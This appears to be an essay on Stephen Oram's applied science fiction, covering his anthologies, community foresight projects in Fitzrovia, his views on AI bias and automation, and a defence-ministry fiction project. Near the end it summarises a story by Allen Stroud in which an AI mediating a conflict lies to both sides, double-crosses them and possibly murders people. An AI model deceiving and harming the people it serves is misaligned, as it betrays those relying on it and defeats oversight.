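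In her Vector review, Mary Branscombe writes that the anthology tries to combine the strengths of science fiction and futurism. Science fiction writers don't have to make their technology plausible. Futurists aim for realism, but their fictional case studies, now so common that IKEA includes them in its research on homes, rarely have much character, plot or drama. Branscombe calls the anthology's technology "(mostly)" plausible.

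The editors joined Aicardi, Black and Steves for a panel at King's, which Zoe Mantas covered for Vector. The panel said that foresight should include people beyond the usual experts, especially those who feel they have no say in decisions that will affect them. Mantas gives the example of Africa, the youngest continent, where the people who will live in its future have had little part in the futures imagined in science fiction. The anthology only partly met the panel's aim of including more people, since it relied on established writers and specialists.

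### "My Vagus Proxy"

Oram's recent story "My Vagus Proxy" came from a smaller collaboration, in which he took his own idea to one scientist. The vagus nerve connects the brain with the gut, and Oram had become interested in how diet and gut microbes affect mental health. King's College London's *In conversation with Stephen Oram and Professor Claire Steves* describes how he emailed Steves a very short outline and asked whether any of it was possible. They had a long meeting over coffee, talked several more times and exchanged many emails while he drafted the story.

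The story is about a community whose poor gut health affects its members' mental health and how they treat the planet. An aid programme supplies prebiotics, which feed useful gut microbes, and postbiotics, which are inactivated microbes or substances that microbes produce. People feel better, treat each other better and then take more care of their surroundings. An AI companion nudges the main character towards healthier choices.

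Her main scientific concern was speed, because major changes in the gut's microbes usually take time. But she told Oram that emerging research on postbiotics and on what microbes produce suggests some short-term effects are possible, and he used this in designing the programme. He told TwinsUK that "the science in the story is solid", which is fair for the general link between gut and mind. The further steps, from a better mood to kinder neighbours and a cleaner environment, are plausible but more speculative, since a happier person might also harm the environment by flying more.

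The AI companion has much the same role as Yoshi, the plastic puppy in "Bits 'N' Bacon", but this story portrays it favourably. Steves particularly liked how the main character changes gradually and almost without noticing. She has seen treatment for problems such as sleep apnoea transform her patients' outlook in a similar way. Patients with sleep apnoea have usually asked for help, though. When a government or an aid programme changes people's minds through their food, they can't easily object because they hardly notice the change.

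The story was one of ten finalists in the Dubai Future Forum's science fiction competition. Oram chose the competition because he hoped that people who shape policy or decide where to invest would read the story and think about the effects of cheap, highly processed food. In Bristol he had written for researchers and a festival audience, but this time he was aiming at people with money, who might be able to give a story some of the traction that the Foresight Lab lacked. The judges liked the story, but being a finalist doesn't show that any investor has acted on it.

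### Fitzrovia Futures 2055

Oram has lived in Fitzrovia, a district of central London, since 1992. In 2025, he and Aicardi began Fitzrovia Futures 2055, which uses the method to discuss what the neighbourhood might be like in thirty years. They had run a similar project with Furtherfield in Finsbury Park in 2019, treating residents as specialists in their own area.

The first stage brought together six local specialists in subjects relevant to the future and five people from the local community. Oram describes the workshops in the Fitzrovia News' *Fitzrovia Futures 2055 short story performance and discussion* (2025). Everyone spent two minutes on their work or on something that mattered to them about the area. They then considered how ideas about the future might look to a teenager, a seventy-year-old or somebody who worked there. This is a simple way to stop people from imagining a future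 that suits only themselves.

Two themes that came up were the mixing of generations and Fitzrovia's identity. Ana Sun, Penny Walker and Oram each wrote a story based on the discussions. Oram's was "The History Bricks". The organisers arranged a public reading and open discussion at the Fitzrovia Chapel for 11 December 2025. Oram hoped that people including parents, students, business owners and homeless people would give their views on the stories, and that some would eventually write their own.

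The project took steps in that direction in 2026. The Fitzrovia News' *Belonging* (2026) announced a walk and workshop on 6 June at which six residents would present their ideas to architects and other building professionals. The organisers were working with networks concerned with climate change and with neurodiversity, the variety in how people's minds work. Another workshop that month was meant to inspire entries for a young people's writing competition. Sumayyah Janan Rahman, 22, won with "The Joyful Playground", which the judges welcomed as a "positive story about the future", according to The Fitzrovia News' *Fitzrovia Futures short story competition winner announced and further events scheduled* (2026).

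These events put residents in touch with architects, so the residents' ideas can influence decisions more directly than the Bristol audience's could. The architects still need clients, money and planning permission before they can act on those ideas.

The next public reading was due at the Fitzrovia Chapel on 7 September 2026. Fitzrovia Futures' *Events* (2025) describes it as a one-off collaboration with Liars' League, a live literature event at which professional actors read new fiction. The stories were to last ten minutes each and be inspired by people who live, work and study in the area. Fitzrovia Chapel's *Fitzrovia Futures 2055 x Liars' League short story evening* advertised stories about illegal rice farms, turf wars with Bloomsbury and Marylebone, community gardens and communal kitchens. Tickets cost £5 in advance, and residents in financial need could ask for free ones. The organisers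 advertised the evening as a performance, whereas the December reading had included time for the audience to discuss the stories.

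## What he says about AI and the responsibilities of fiction

Oram's characters are often harsher about AI than he is. The resistance in *We Are Not Anonymous* calls unfettered belief in AI "species suicide", but Oram himself has said he is optimistic about both technology and people. Most of his non-fiction statements about AI come from the BCS interview, which took place between 2017 and 2019, and the guest editorial he wrote for Vector in December 2022.

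### Bias, automation and power

When Richards asked what was keeping him up at night, Oram named the unintended consequences of mixing messy humans with code. He was thinking especially of unplanned connections between devices, as in "The Thrown-Away Things".

He was also concerned about machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer. He said people were probably putting bias into such systems without realising it, but wondered whether AI could also remove some of the bias institutions already have. Both are possible. Suppose officials in a benefits office have for years turned down more people from one housing estate than from others with the same needs. A system trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same. But anyone with access to the system can submit an application twice, changing only the address, and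 compare the results, which is hard to do with an office full of people. Someone still has to run the test and have the authority to act on the results.

He also predicted that automation would come with a universal basic income after a very difficult journey, though he "wouldn't necessarily put money on this". He worried about who would be in charge afterwards. He reasoned that companies that automate production still need customers, so they would in effect give people the money to buy their products, even if it passed through the tax system first. He asked whether shareholders would then "call the shots" or whether society could stay democratic.

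Voters could still tax and regulate the companies. But if, say, five companies paid most of a country's taxes, any one of them could put everybody's income at risk by threatening to leave. People who live on a basic income have no work to withdraw, so they couldn't strike as workers can when an employer puts pressure on them. Oram called this a prediction of a problem and hoped the right governance would be in place.

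He raised a similar issue about healthcare, where more treatments mean harder decisions about who gets them. He told Richards he is most interested in whether people should use what technology makes possible, who decides, and how everyone else can understand enough to join the debate.

### Killer robots and mundane AI

In the Vector editorial *Futures*, Oram complains that science fiction "doesn't always warn us about the right things". He writes that it tends to focus on robots taking over and killing everybody, when the mundane aspects of AI are more likely to have serious consequences for society. He starts from the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car. Oram wants people to then discuss whether the car is worth the traffic jam. A story in which robots kill everybody doesn't help much with that discussion, since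 nobody would think the technology was worth it, but people can reasonably disagree about an AI that shortens a waiting list and makes some mistakes.

One of his long-term concerns is how far people will keep delegating decisions to technology because they believe it is more rational, and so more accurate, than they are. This went wrong in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A self-learning model that helped select claims for checking treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that most of the AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and policing is some form of machine learning, but that recent science fiction has been reluctant to reflect this.

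However, a more likely harm isn't necessarily more important. A one per cent chance that AI kills everybody would deserve a lot of attention even if biased software were certain. Oram gives no probabilities and doesn't compare the size of the harms. His argument works better as advice to writers, because there are already many stories about robot uprisings, and another would probably add less to public debate than a story about a benefits office.

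Mundane and extreme risks are also hard to separate, because ordinary changes might have extreme results. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future by becoming economically obsolete and politically marginalised, even if every AI does exactly what it's told. Oram had already raised a smaller version of this worry in his question about shareholders and basic income.

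He doesn't seem to have published a fuller view of AI risk since 2024. The closest is probably a March 2026 podcast episode, *Zoefuturism, Symbiotic Worlds, and Applied Science Fiction with Stephen Oram*, in which he and the host discussed whether humanity has a future without AI.

### Accuracy, warnings and hope

When Vector asked Oram to edit the issue, he was wondering whether a writer of near-future fiction has a moral duty to be accurate rather than sensational, and whether such fiction affects the future at all. If it had no effect, its accuracy would hardly matter.

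As evidence that fiction has an effect, Oram cites *Better Made Up*, a 2013 working paper by Caroline Bassett, Ed Steinmueller and Georgina Voss for the innovation foundation Nesta. They say engineers very rarely turn a fictional technology directly into a real one. More often, fiction influences how people discuss and regulate a technology, inspires groups such as hackers or the military, or affects how the public judges science. Oram also cites the novelist Cory Doctorow, who argued in 2020 that stories work as "intuition pumps". They change people's sense of what is likely to happen and what they could do about it, so writing them can be a form of activism.

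Oram concludes that fiction influences what researchers study and invent, and that its predictions affect the future if one takes "predictions" and "affect" in "their broadest sense". That is a big qualification, since a prediction in this sense needn't come true or have the effect the writer wanted. He thinks fiction has some responsibility to be accurate, but a story also has to be attractive or people will ignore it. He wants to "warn and inspire, but not demoralise", and thinks a story should lead to some action, even if only a subtle shift in people's understanding or behaviour.

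These aims can conflict. If the most likely outcome of a technology is grim, an accurate story about it may well be demoralising, and an encouraging one may mislead. Oram's advice to readers helps here, because he tells them not to treat any one story as a prediction and to look at a wide range of stories for a sense of where society might be heading. If they read this way, a grim story only has to be a fair account of one possibility.

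Reading a lot isn't enough, though. If Oram is right about what science fiction dwells on, its readers get a skewed sample. Someone who read fifty stories about AI and found murderous robots in thirty of them might conclude that murder was the most likely outcome.

### Four approaches to applied science fiction

The same issue, Vector's *Futures* (2023), opens with an editorial by Jo Lindsay Walton and Polina Levontin. They describe four ways science fiction might do something practical, and see serious drawbacks in all of them.

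The most familiar use of science fiction is to model possible futures. A writer starts from a plausible premise and works out what would follow, so that policymakers can notice risks early. But Walton and Levontin see no reason to think writers are good at this. More often, writers illustrate somebody else's model of the future. Militaries have hired them to make experts' scenarios more moving, which can strengthen whatever biases the experts had.

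Fiction might instead change what people regard as possible or normal. A story about Martian invaders can do this as well as a realistic one, because the aim is to make the reader's own world look unfamiliar. But Walton and Levontin doubt that fiction does this more reliably than falling in love, becoming disabled or moving to another country.

Science fiction also sometimes frames new things by supplying words and concepts for them, as with William Gibson's "cyberspace", but writers can't control this. Very few of their invented words catch on, and the ones that do often change meaning.

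The remaining approach is to "supercharge activism". Activists combine science fiction with work that might bring about change anyway, such as training in nonviolent direct action. Walton and Levontin's main example is the activist adrienne maree brown, who draws on Octavia Butler's novels in her book *Emergent Strategy*. They caution that a maxim such as "Never a failure, always a lesson" lacks the context a novel would give it, and that a movement sometimes has only one chance to get things right.

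Oram finds the activist approach "incredibly attractive", having often been partly inside the mainstream and partly outside it. This approach relies on the story less than the others do, because the movement brings about most of the change. That also makes it hard to tell how much the story contributed.

Walton and Levontin suggest that science fiction does make important differences, but that nobody yet has a comprehensive theory of how. They say creative people have a strong interest in promoting the power of their work, and wonder whether anyone has a strong interest in checking it. They also ask whether practically everybody buys applied science fiction once and nobody buys it twice, though they think this goes "a little too far".

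Oram quotes this suggestion and asks readers to keep an open mind. He replies that he and Christine Aicardi had worked on numerous projects over seven years, often with experts who came back, so there must be "some perceived value". That is a fair answer to the point about the snack. But experts might return because they enjoy the work, and the Bristol evaluation didn't measure whether it had changed their research. Mantas (2024) reports in *Who Writes the Future* that the College of Policing's library copy of *All Tomorrow's Futures* is almost always out on loan. People in policing evidently want to read it, but the loans don't show what they do differently afterwards.

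### The defence project

Oram's belief that fiction has effects made it harder for him to decide whether to join Creative Futures, in which science fiction writers and researchers from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) discussed the next hundred years. Dstl, an agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, had approached him after he gave a talk at the Royal Anthropological Institute, and this led to the invitation. Oram leans towards anarchism, by which he means that communities should act for themselves and delegate upwards only what they can't deal with locally, whereas a defence ministry works more or less from the top down.

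He considered the view that it's better to be in the room and the view that "mere contact will taint". He asked others whether he could trust the agency, and talked to its principal anthropologist. He reasoned that if fiction does influence the future, he might be helping to avoid a conflict or helping the UK to be "top dog" in one. He joined, and wrote that he believed this was right but was keeping a close eye on the project.

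In *Creative Futures* (2023), Allen Stroud, a science fiction writer who ran the project at Coventry University, makes the case for taking part. He argues that defence includes planning that can prevent wars and that people who join a conversation can shape it. He also thinks the discussions could not lead to anything like the atomic bomb, because they involve no applied science or experiments. But if the discussions can shape defence policy, they can also make it worse without anybody inventing a weapon. In the same issue of Vector, Will Slocombe warns that imagined futures might lead to dangerous pre-emptive military action. Oram's reasoning is more consistent on this point, because he accepted that his contribution might do harm.

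Keeping a close eye on the project is a weak safeguard, though, because a writer who came to dislike it could stop attending but couldn't take back the ideas. Stroud planned discussions on six themes, including the environment, governance and potential conflicts, and wrote reports on them for Dstl. He expected people to take the reports to other meetings and amend the details. Oram didn't say what would make him leave. The project also brought together established writers and defence researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the bottom-up politics behind his decision.

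Some of the results became public in 2025, when Stroud's anthology *Creative Futures* came out with a story by Oram. Coventry University (2026) lists wars fought by autonomous machines and AI that makes life-and-death decisions among the anthology's themes. In one of Stroud's own stories, an AI assigned to resolve a conflict between two countries lies to both sides, double-crosses them and possibly murders people, until everyone is too scared to continue.

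Dstl also commissioned Singer and Cole to write *Stories From Tomorrow*, a book of "useful fiction" about possible threats over the next twenty years, so at least one organisation has commissioned this kind of work twice. Outsiders may never find out whether either book changed a decision, since much defence planning is secret.

### Thrutopian stories and who takes part

By 2026 Oram had found a source of tension outside dystopia. He told Boots Shoes and Fashion he had come to think that conflict is part of the journey from dystopia to utopia, though people often say it is possible only in a dystopia. People who try to improve a society have opponents, and they also disagree with each other.

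Thrutopian stories are about that journey. The novelist Manda Scott thinks they should give readers a future to want, the means and route to reach it, and the freedom to set off. Denise Baden, who runs a project for climate fiction, warns that frightening stories can backfire, leading people to blame marginalised groups or panic buy. Both set out their arguments in *Thrutopia with Manda Scott and Denise Baden*. If Baden is right, Oram has a practical reason not to demoralise readers. Discussing "My Vagus Proxy" with TwinsUK, he said he was interested in how to reverse a "debilitating sense of doom" about the environment, both physical and mental.

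*Zoefuturism* (Ooi and Oram, 2026) introduces an approach to science fiction, named by the writer Yen Ooi, that treats constant change and relationships as basic to life. Oram writes there that he has been sceptical of absolutes since his teens. He would rather check whether things are going in the right direction than set fixed goals. But people can also disagree about which direction is right. A busy parent might welcome an AI that gives patients faster diagnoses and ends most of their contact with doctors, while a lonely widower might see it as a loss.

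Who takes part in the discussion therefore matters. In his editorial, Oram calls inclusion "crucial" and asks organisers to consider who has the access and time to think about the future, then to bring in the people who don't. He expects resistance from those with power. He quotes the researcher Andrew Merrie, who says that calling something implausible is often a way of excluding people from the conversation. This complicates Oram's concern for accuracy, because the specialists who check a story also influence what counts as plausible. A scientist is well placed to judge how fast gut microbes change, for example, but has no special authority on whether a neighbourhood could run its own clinic.

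Oram also wants projects to treat everyone's expertise as equal. Equal payment is one way to do this, but specialists often attend as part of a job that already pays them. He therefore prefers to make the equality explicit in the introductions and activities. The Fitzrovia workshops, for example, gave everyone two minutes to introduce themselves. A resident who misses an evening shift to attend would still need to be paid.
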